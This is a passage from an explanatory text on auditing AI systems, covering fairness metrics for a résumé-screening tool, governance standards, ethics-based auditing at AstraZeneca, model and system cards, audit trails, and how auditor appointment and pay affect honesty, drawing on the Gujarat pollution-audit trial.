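The rule is losing its official backing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans employment discrimination. OPM, which sets personnel rules for the federal government, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review noted that the EEOC had said rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Title VII still allows claims over practices that disadvantage a group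 without any intent to discriminate. Auditors can still use 0.80, but someone now has to justify the figure on its merits.

#### Choosing another measure

A different measure can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose 200 of the men and 110 of the women meet the job's requirements, and everyone the tool selected is among them. In that case, it selected 60 per cent of both the qualified men and the qualified women, a ratio of 1. The vendor could reasonably call that fair. A critic could reply that the requirements favour men, or that the managers who assessed the candidates favoured them, and the auditor can't settle that dispute with arithmetic.

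The figure changes even when the same decisions are counted as rejections instead of acceptances. The tool rejected 70 per cent of the men and 78 per cent of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.90 (70 ÷ 78).

#### Small groups and missing answers

With small groups, chance can easily push the ratio below the four-fifths threshold. If the tool selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the women's impact ratio is 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. Even if every applicant has a 30 per cent chance of selection regardless of sex, the women's rate will fall below four-fifths of the men's about 38 per cent of the time with ten men and ten women, compared with about 3 per cent of the time with 400 men and 300 women.

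A criterion should therefore set a minimum group size or require a significance test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the gap between 30 and 22 per cent in the larger example, a standard test gives about 2 per cent, so chance is not a very good explanation. The test doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter, so an auditor also needs the impact ratio. Among 50,000 men and 50,000 women, chance would almost never produce rates of 30 and 29 per cent, but the impact ratio would be 0.97, which is close to parity.

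Applicants who don't state their sex add more uncertainty. Gerchick and colleagues bound it by assuming that all these applicants belong to one group. Suppose another 50 people left the question blank. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 66 ÷ 350 and their impact ratio 0.63, with the men's rate unchanged. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 116 ÷ 350 and the ratio 1.10. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who reports 0.73 without mentioning the 50 makes the result look more certain than it is.

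### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that picked names at random from a large pool would have an impact ratio close to 1 but would be useless. The ratio doesn't measure validity, which is whether the tool assesses something the job requires. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, by former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), treats validity as the basic question about any screening device under civil rights law. An auditor can look for validity by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance at work, but only for the people the employer hired, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

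An auditor who compares only race and sex, which is all Local Law 144 requires, won't detect discrimination by disability or age. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday alleges both. Both are also hard to add to the calculation. Employers often don't know which applicants are disabled, and an average over all disabled people could hide a fault that affects only a few of them, such as a video interview that gives lower scores to people who stammer. For age, the auditor has to choose a cutoff, and comparing applicants over 40 with younger ones might miss a problem that starts at 55.

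People who never applied don't appear in the figures. If the wording of an advertisement puts off most women, the few who apply may still pass at the same rate as the men.

Separate ratios for race and sex can also hide what happens to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. If the tool selects 32 of 100 white men, 28 of 100 Black men, 28 of 100 white women and 20 of 100 Black women, the impact ratio is exactly 0.80 both for women and for Black applicants. But the tool selects Black women at only 0.63 times the rate of white men.

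### Criteria for products and criteria for procedures

An impact ratio of at least 0.80 is a criterion for how a product behaves. An auditor can also check how an organisation works, for instance whether a manager reviews the bias tests before each release.

| | Product's behaviour | Organisation's procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a criterion | The impact ratio over the past six months is at least 0.80 | The head of product reviews the ratio before each release and records a decision |
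| Typical evidence | Application logs, test results | Policies, minutes, interviews, a sample of records |
| What a pass leaves open | Whether the next version will behave as well | Whether the tool treats applicants fairly |

ISO/IEC 42001, a widely used standard that two international standards bodies published in 2023, deals mainly with procedures. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines for managing an organisation's AI. An organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself and correct failures. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The standard does not set a minimum impact ratio or accuracy rate, and organisations decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

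The AI Risk Management Framework, published in the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance and has no certificate. Its four functions are govern (set policies and roles), map (work out how people will use a system and whom it could harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide what to do about them). The guidance includes evaluating fairness and documenting the results, so it comes closer to assessing the product itself. But organisations decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable, so an auditor must add thresholds before using the framework.

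A company can therefore pass an audit of its procedures while its product fails a reasonable test of fairness. Suppose the résumé vendor calculates the impact ratio every quarter and gets 0.73, which means the tool selects women at 73 per cent of the men's rate. The head of product decides that the risk is acceptable because employers can change the cut-off score, and signs a memo explaining why. An auditor may find that the company followed all its procedures, even though the disparity remains.

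Procedures are still worth auditing. A vendor that never tests for bias might have a tool with an impact ratio of 0.95 by luck, and would not notice if the next update of the language model lowered it to 0.70.

### Mittelstadt's argument

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles or values for AI. Reviewers had noticed that many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, a resemblance that gave them some credibility. Mittelstadt argues that principles have influenced medicine because medicine has supports that AI development lacks.

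Doctors share a broad aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. Companies that develop AI owe their main duty to shareholders, and nobody's interests come first in the way a patient's do. Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, sometimes in response to atrocities, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on human beings. The codes of the main computing associations are short and abstract by comparison.

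Medicine also has ways of putting its principles into practice, including ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents. Mittelstadt found no method with a comparable record in commercial AI development. Patients can also sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can bar that doctor from practising, whereas a programmer expelled from a computing association can still work as a programmer.

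He supports the point about sanctions with research on professional codes. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

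Mittelstadt also thinks that agreement on principles can hide deep disagreement. People hold sincere and reasonable views of fairness that conflict, and they discover this only when someone has to make a specific choice, such as whether to compare all applicants or only the qualified ones. Meanwhile, a company can endorse "fairness" without giving anything up, improve its reputation and give lawmakers a reason not to regulate.

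Mittelstadt wrote that AI had no unified regulatory framework, but the EU has since passed one, with fines for violations. His point about translating principles into practice has held up better. Verma and colleagues note that the EU AI Act relies on explainability, meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its results, but does not specify techniques for achieving it. They add that auditors lack standard measures of dataset quality.

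### Ethics-based auditing as a reply

Mittelstadt himself recommended independent ethical auditing, so in replying to him, its supporters are partly trying to supply what he found missing. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) describes a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms, including ones that go beyond the law. An auditor may examine the rationale for a system's decisions, its source code or the effects of its outputs. The auditor may even work for the company, provided the audit runs independently of day-to-day management.

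They see choosing between incompatible definitions of fairness as a political question, so they don't expect auditors to discover the right one. Instead, they think an audit should bring the choice into the open and reach an answer that people can at least defend in public. They want audits to continue throughout a system's life and inform its redesign, since a single test may not predict how the system will behave in the real world.

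An auditor needs criteria to check against. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, where no universal standard exists, internal auditors should hold a company to its own declared principles before it deploys a model. This gives the company's public promises some weight internally, but a company can word its principles so loosely that it can hardly break them.

Ethics-based auditing is a plausible answer to the complaint that nobody has a method for translating principles into practice. It does less to close the other gaps, because an audit creates no duty to the public and carries no penalty of its own. Mökander and Floridi accept much of this. They list 16 constraints, including confusion over who audits whom, auditors' lack of access, and companies that try to game the process. They also warn that powerful companies may not correct the faults an audit finds. They propose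 that governments keep the power to impose sanctions and to authorise independent agencies to do the auditing.

### The AstraZeneca audit

The drug company AstraZeneca tried out ethics-based auditing. In November 2020 its board published principles for data and AI, including fairness, privacy and accountability. The company then broke each principle into more concrete statements in a compliance document. One statement under fairness is "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". This is more specific than "fair", but it has no measure or threshold and only requires effort, so an auditor would struggle to show that someone had breached it.

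In late 2021 AstraZeneca hired a professional services firm to assess how far the business had adopted the principles. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the university administered it. Three AstraZeneca employees who helped lead the roll-out of the principles also co-wrote a companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022).

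The auditors reviewed the company's overall AI governance and looked at selected projects in depth. They worked from interviews and sample documents and did not test any models or examine code, datasets or outputs in detail. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of employees' time, on top of the auditors' fee.

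#### What proved hard

AstraZeneca spent "countless meetings" deciding which systems the principles covered, according to Mökander and colleagues. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical methods. The company eventually stopped trying to define AI precisely and listed examples instead. The principles covered an automated test that sorts patients into arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis.

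This was a sensible compromise, but it did not produce an inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify and select projects for close review. A manager could presumably have kept a troubled project out of the review.

AstraZeneca's business areas also operate independently, and they understood "risk" differently. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. The auditors could not fully check systems from outside suppliers. Mökander and colleagues warn that if a company's rules cover only the systems it builds itself, managers may outsource the risky ones. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the company's existing procurement checks.

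It was also unclear how to measure success. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, rather than using yes-or-no checklists, which can turn an audit into box-ticking. Mökander and Floridi found these discussions the most fruitful part of the audit. But a second auditor might hear different answers and reach a different conclusion.

#### What changed

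Much of the change came before the audit began. Managers who knew that auditors were coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed procedures to show that they were following the principles. Several employees worried that preparing for the audit was taking too much attention. Yet when the audit took place, about a year after the board published the principles, people in some parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document.

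The study gives no evidence that any AI system at AstraZeneca became fairer or safer. Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of auditing, not to measure its effects on the systems. They conclude that an audit without technical tests can verify claims about a company's quality management, but not claims about the effects a self-learning system may have over time.

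## Writing ethics reports that tie claims to people and stages

An auditor usually arrives after the important decisions have been made, and sometimes after the people who made them have left the company. The auditor then depends on records written at the time. AI companies already produce several kinds of report that could help, but many of the entries are too vague to check.

### A vague entry and a checkable one

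Suppose the vendor of the résumé-screening tool puts this in its ethics report:

> We are committed to fairness. We regularly test our products for bias and take appropriate action where necessary.

An auditor would struggle to show that any of this is false. "Regularly" could mean once every three years, "bias" has no measure, and the appropriate action could be none at all. A more useful entry would look like this:

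> On 9 March 2026, during the testing stage for version 4.2, our evaluation team compared selection rates for 400 men and 300 women, using six months of application logs from one employer. The women's impact ratio was 0.73, below our minimum of 0.80. The head of product is accountable for this result and has stopped sales of version 4.2 to new customers. The training team will deliver a corrected version by 30 April, and the evaluation team will repeat the test by 15 May. If the ratio is still below 0.80, the head of product will withdraw the tool.

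Now the auditor can recalculate the 0.73 from the logs, look through the sales records after 9 March, and ask for a second result dated 15 May or earlier. If nobody repeated the test, the auditor knows whom to ask about it. The detail also makes it easy to see that the vendor has stated no plan for existing customers, who are still using version 4.2.

The second entry is much more awkward to publish because a written record of failures gives regulators evidence against the company, as close monitoring does. A vendor might reasonably give the full entry to its auditor and customers and publish a shorter version, as long as the two are consistent.

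An experiment that Mittelstadt cites suggests that general statements may also have little influence on developers. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to say what they would do in 11 ethical dilemmas. About half, chosen at random, saw a short version of the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, with a link to the full text. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

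One dilemma resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. None of the 19 students who mentioned the real scandal would write the software, while the other students were significantly more willing to do so.

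This experiment is old and used hypothetical choices, and its groups may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured only the code's added effect. It didn't test ethics reports, so it can't show that naming an owner and a deadline would work better. The Dieselgate result suggests that a real case may influence developers more than a principle does, although students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

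### The main kinds of report

The kinds of report in common use cover different stages of development, and few of them have to carry anybody's signature.

| Report | Stage | Who writes it | Who signs it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Design | The provider's staff or internal auditors | No general rule | Its date, and whom the writers consulted |
| Datasheet | Data | Whoever made the dataset | Usually nobody | The contents of the dataset, if it is available |
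| Model card | Training and testing | The model developer | Usually nobody | The test results, if the model and test data are available |
| System card | Release | The developer | The company issues it in its own name | Some of the tests, by repeating them on the released system |
| Frontier safety framework | Release | The developer | The company issues it in its own name | Whether the company published what it promised |
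| Hiroshima report | The whole organisation | The organisation | The organisation attests to its accuracy | Public policies and documents it cites |

A company with a responsibility matrix can itself fill the gap in the fourth column by adding to each report the post accountable for the task, the name of the person who held it, and the date they approved the text.

#### Design: impact assessments

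Before anyone builds a system, an impact assessment predicts how it could affect people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the 2020 proposal for internal audits, gives this task to internal auditors, who identify the social, economic and cultural harms the system might cause and then judge how severe they would be in the particular setting. Under the proposal, the assessment informs an ethical review, which should include independent experts and members of marginalised groups. The paper does not specify who should sign the assessment or the review.

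For the résumé tool, a good assessment might predict that the model will mark down people who stopped work because of illness. No outsider can verify that prediction when the vendor makes it, but an auditor can check whether the assessment is dated before the first training run, since one written afterwards can't have influenced the design. The auditor can also ask the people consulted for the assessment whether it reflects what they said.

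#### Data: datasheets

Datasheets come from electronics, where manufacturers publish each component's operating characteristics and recommended uses. The makers of a dataset similarly describe how they collected it, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it, whether it concerns people, and what it is suitable for. A supplier of past hiring records, for instance, should state which employers they came from and which years they cover.

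An outside auditor who has the data can count how many records come from women or from people over 40. To find out whether those people agreed to this use of their records, the auditor also needs the supplier's contracts or consent forms.

#### Training and testing: model cards

A model card describes how the developer built a model, what the developer intended it for, which data the testers used, and how well the model works for different groups of people. Developers often publish these cards alongside their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

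The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now out of date because its data come from October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It found 74,970 models on Hugging Face, of which 32,111, or 42.8 per cent, had a card. Models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers, some of whom worked at Hugging Face, searched the cards for keywords to see which of the usual sections each contained.

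| Section | All 32,111 cards | The 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described what they had done, but much less often reported how well it worked or where it failed. Even these figures overstate the cards' quality, since a keyword search doesn't measure whether a section is accurate or useful. Model-building software had automatically inserted the text that made up most of the 639 environmental sections. When developers reported test results, they tended to give one score for the whole test set, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

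Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding detailed model cards increased downloads. One of them wrote cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each, and they compared the models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. The first batch, of 26 models, showed no benefit, possibly because the following weeks included Thanksgiving. In the second batch, of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent, while those of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads measure a model's popularity, so the experiment does not show whether people used the models more carefully.

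*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, suggests that some of this has improved. It examined 100 cards on the same site and found evaluation metrics in more than 90 per cent of them, but information on interpretability (how far people can understand the model's workings) in only about 20 per cent. The two studies chose and read their cards differently, so the rise in evaluation from 15 to over 90 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress.

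An auditor with the model and the test data can rerun the tests reported on a card. The résumé vendor, which rents its language model, probably has neither the developer's test data nor the right to inspect the model. It can run its own tests through the developer's service, and its report should then distinguish its own results from those it copied.

#### Release: system cards and frontier safety frameworks

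A system card covers a whole system at release, including the safeguards around the model, the tests the company ran and the risks it found. Outsiders can try some of the tests on the released system, but the company may have run them on an earlier version or with the safeguards off, and outsiders often lack the details needed to repeat them properly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that developers of large models commonly report evaluations but seldom explain their methods well enough for others to reproduce them.

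A frontier safety framework is a company's general policy for its most advanced models, which some US state laws now require the largest developers to publish. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Microsoft, for example, tracks capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and advanced autonomy. It promises to publish each model's relevant evaluations and risk classification, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's framework 58 per cent for transparency.

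Anyone can check whether Microsoft has published a risk classification for a particular model, but it is much harder to tell whether the information it withheld was dangerous or merely embarrassing. The framework lets employees report concerns about how the company applies it, anonymously if they wish, so those who know the answer can raise the problem.

#### The whole organisation: Hiroshima reports

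The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, collects reports on how organisations follow it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions organisations answer are based on the code's 11 actions and cover topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports.

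The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in May, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. This makes it easier to assign responsibility, because the language-model company, the vendor and the employer in the résumé example would each have to describe their own part. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new version.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report every year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. It does not require a named officer to make that attestation. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but not whether the answers are true.

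The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list if the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Delisting is a mild penalty, but it is one of the few consequences attached to any of these documents. Since the OECD doesn't verify the answers, it would normally have to learn of a false answer from someone else, such as an employee, a journalist or an auditor. Brookings, a US research institute, reviewed the framework in January 2026. It found that the format made reports hard to compare and recommended stronger verification.

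Most large companies have no comparable form to fill in. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged none. For the same study, a panel of experts judged which kinds of company were most responsible for dealing with each risk, but those companies were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and only 15 per cent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

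A company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public, and the sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange. Still, outsiders can't tell from such documents whether a company has accepted responsibility for a risk. Saeri and colleagues recommend that reporting frameworks ask companies which risks they face and which measures address each one. An auditor could then look for risks with no matching measure, like empty rows in a responsibility matrix.

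### How much leading AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies that build large general-purpose models that others build products on. Its researchers check for 100 kinds of information and award a company one point for each kind it discloses. In the 2025 edition, 34 points concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. The researchers ask each company for a report, gather the information themselves if it doesn't provide one, and let companies respond before the scores are final.

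The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. In the latest edition, which covers 13 companies, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The rise and the fall both reflect more than changes in openness. In 2024 the researchers began accepting new disclosures that companies made specially for the index, which accounted for much of the improvement. In 2025 they replaced many of the indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, made several harder to satisfy. Only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted that year agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

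Some of the decline was real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, which seems too large a drop to explain by stricter marking alone.

Several of the missing disclosures would matter to an auditor. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model trained on those questions can score well from memory. Companies were also particularly secretive about what their training data contained and how people used their models. The résumé vendor would need to know what was in the training data to judge whether the language model had learned from biased text, and usage information might show whether other customers used the model for hiring.

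The index records whether a company disclosed something, so a company can earn a point for describing a poor practice. It also provides little information about individual responsibility. One indicator covers how the developer organises the employees who build and release the model, and another covers whether a review body assesses the model before release, but neither definition mentions the person who approved the release.

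### SMACTR: an internal audit that leaves a trail

Separate reports are more useful when somebody collects and compares them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes a procedure for this called SMACTR, short for scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering documents and other records), testing and reflection. The paper illustrates the steps with an invented company that makes a smile detector for photo booths.

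1. **Scoping.** The product team gives the internal auditors its plan for the product and a statement of the principles it claims to follow. The auditors write the impact assessment and the ethical review. They consider who could come to harm, and at this point barely touch the system.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who worked on the system and what each person contributed, then interview them. They also begin a list of the ways the system could fail and the consequences of each failure, a technique that engineers call failure modes and effects analysis. The smile detector might fail autistic people, or people from cultures where it is unusual to smile in photographs.
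3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to see whether the product team has produced the documents it should have, including the datasheet and model card. The datasheet for the smile detector's photographs would reveal that nearly 78 per cent of the people in them were 45 or younger.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the risks they ranked highest. They then rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is. In the example, they find that the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups.
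5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles, and they and the engineers write a plan to deal with the problems. For the photo booth, they might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic shutter off unless the customer turns it on. In a second invented example, a tool for screening reports of child abuse, the company might cancel the project.

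At the end, the auditors assemble a design history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices. It contains or points to all the documents from the earlier steps, and the auditors summarise it in a final report. The aim is to let someone reconstruct the main decisions later.

An outside auditor often learns more from the file than from the summary. Suppose an older customer complains that the photo booth never detects her smile. The auditor can start with the test results for her age group, check the datasheet to see whether the developers knew that older faces were scarce, and use the record of contributors to find who chose the photographs. The action plan should show whether anyone promised to fix the problem. If the company knew and did nothing, the auditor can report on that decision as well as on the product.

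When records are missing, SMACTR lets internal auditors require the product team to write them afterwards, or the auditors can write them. A late record is better than none, but a reason written down in June is weak evidence of why the team chose a dataset in January. The file should therefore mark such documents as late and name the person who wrote them.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit and that an audit can turn into reputation management. It does not specify how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be, so the company has to set its own criteria. The paper's invented examples explain the procedure well, but they cannot replace a trial in a real company.

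### Audit trails that cross company boundaries

A design history file describes one company's work up to the time of the audit. The résumé vendor could have a perfect file in March and switch to a new language model in April. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) instead propose a continuous log that software and people add to as they work. The EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The proposed log would record human decisions alongside technical events.

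At the handoff from the language-model company to the résumé vendor, the vendor would record:

- the exact version of the model and how the vendor obtained it;
- any licence terms or other restrictions on its use;
- the model card or system card that the vendor relied on;
- the intended and excluded uses, and any risks that call for extra tests;
- the team that chose the model, the owner of the finished system, and whoever authorised the choice.

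When the employer starts using the tool, further entries would record which version went live, its settings, who can change them, who approved the launch and on what conditions. One condition might be that the employer tries the tool in a single department first. If an applicant from another department later complained, an auditor could see that someone had used the tool outside its approved scope.

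The log records human decisions as approvals, waivers or attestations. A waiver records that someone allowed an exception to a rule, for example by releasing an update before the bias test was finished. An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, for example that the vendor has a licence for its data. Each entry names the person or role that made the decision and gives the reasons, any limits and the supporting documents.

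The log is designed to reveal tampering. Each entry has a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, its recorded hash no longer matches its text. But a company that controls the whole file could alter an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on. Ojewale and colleagues suggest having each organisation sign its entries cryptographically or lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service. Either would make such changes harder to conceal.

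Companies are unlikely to show one another their full logs, so the proposal lets a company share a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless details such as the model's version number, and keep the rest private. An auditor could use these references to confirm that the vendor and the language-model company meant the same version. If the vendor's log recorded a move to a new version on 3 June and no bias test until August, the auditor would have a dated finding and the name of the person who approved the change.

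Such a log appears technically feasible so far. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version for common AI software, but their example cases, including a bank's mortgage chatbot, are imaginary. They have not shown that companies would keep honest logs or that auditors would use them well. They also note that a log shows the order of events, not their causes. If women's selection rate fell the week after an update, the update may have caused the drop, or different people may have applied.

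A log also omits any decision that nobody records, such as a release that a head of product approves by telephone. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that stricter versions of the log for high-risk uses could require an approval entry before any entry that puts a system into use. An auditor who found a launch without an approval entry would then know that somebody had either skipped the approval or failed to record it.

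## Choosing a competent and independent auditor

The company that wrote the logs and reports usually chooses who checks them. If the résumé vendor wants an audit, it picks the auditor, agrees the scope and pays the bill. A third-party auditor can still lack independence, which is freedom from ties that reward a favourable result. An auditor has such a tie if it hopes the vendor will hire it again next year.

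*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes two voluntary audits of hiring tools that had this weakness. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation of only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. Pymetrics, another vendor, took part in a "cooperative audit" and helped to frame the auditors' questions. Both audits' findings may have been correct, but outsiders can't tell what the auditors would have found if they had set the scope and questions themselves.

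### The choices

Whoever designs an audit scheme has five decisions to make about the auditor.

| Decision | Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The company | It can quickly find a specialist in its kind of system | It can also find a lenient one |
| | A regulator or accreditation body | The auditor doesn't owe the company its job | Someone must keep a list of competent auditors and match them to systems |
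| Who pays? | The company, at a negotiated price | It is simple and needs no public money | Auditors can compete by doing less work |
| | A central fund, at a set fee | The company can't use the fee to reward a good report | One fee won't suit every system |
| May the auditor sell the company other services? | Yes | A consultant already knows the system | A bad report could cost the auditor a larger contract |
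| | No | This removes the temptation | Fewer experts remain eligible |
| How long may one auditor serve? | Without limit | The auditor gets to know the company | Familiarity can make the auditor lenient |
| | For a fixed term | A newcomer may notice what the last auditor missed | The newcomer has to learn the system from scratch |
| Who checks the auditor? | Its customers | This costs nothing extra | Customers may prefer a lenient auditor |
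| | A public board or a second auditor | Careless auditors risk exposure | Someone has to pay for the checks |

A regulator could finance a central fund without taxpayers' money by charging every company a levy and paying the auditors from it. The companies would then bear the cost without controlling the payment.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how auditors are appointed and paid comes from pollution audits in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants, which had to hire and pay an audit firm themselves. The scheme's formal safeguards required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that filed false reports.

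Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

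Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
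- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

#### False reports and pollution

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7 per cent of these plants, but the colleges found them above it at 59 per cent. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not suspiciously low, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

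Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

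About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction was modest relative to the usual variation in readings, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten.

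The trial has two main limits. About 30 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, so the results on honesty cover only those that did. Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor might take a higher fee and still invent the readings.

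#### What carries over to AI

The argument about incentives applies well to AI auditing. Certification, limits on length of service and the threat of losing certification are standard proposals for AI auditors. Gujarat had all three, but its auditors still filed false readings while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

Repeat checks would work for some AI criteria. A second auditor who recalculates the résumé tool's impact ratio from the same application logs should get the same figure, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But the engineering colleges took their own samples, while a second auditor who relies on the vendor's logs would miss any applications the vendor had deleted. The auditor would therefore need to get some records from the employer.

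An audit that depends on judgement, as AstraZeneca's did, is much harder to repeat, and a regulator could hardly pay such auditors by accuracy. Often there is no standard test to repeat, either. For example, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that no easy benchmark exists for an AI agent that decides whether a customer has validly contested an insurance decision.

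Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered than the trial needed, and a pollution audit took three visits of about a day each, while AstraZeneca's audit took 14 weeks. A central fund for AI audits would have to set fees by the size and difficulty of the system, and a regulator would probably have to choose at random from a few specialists.

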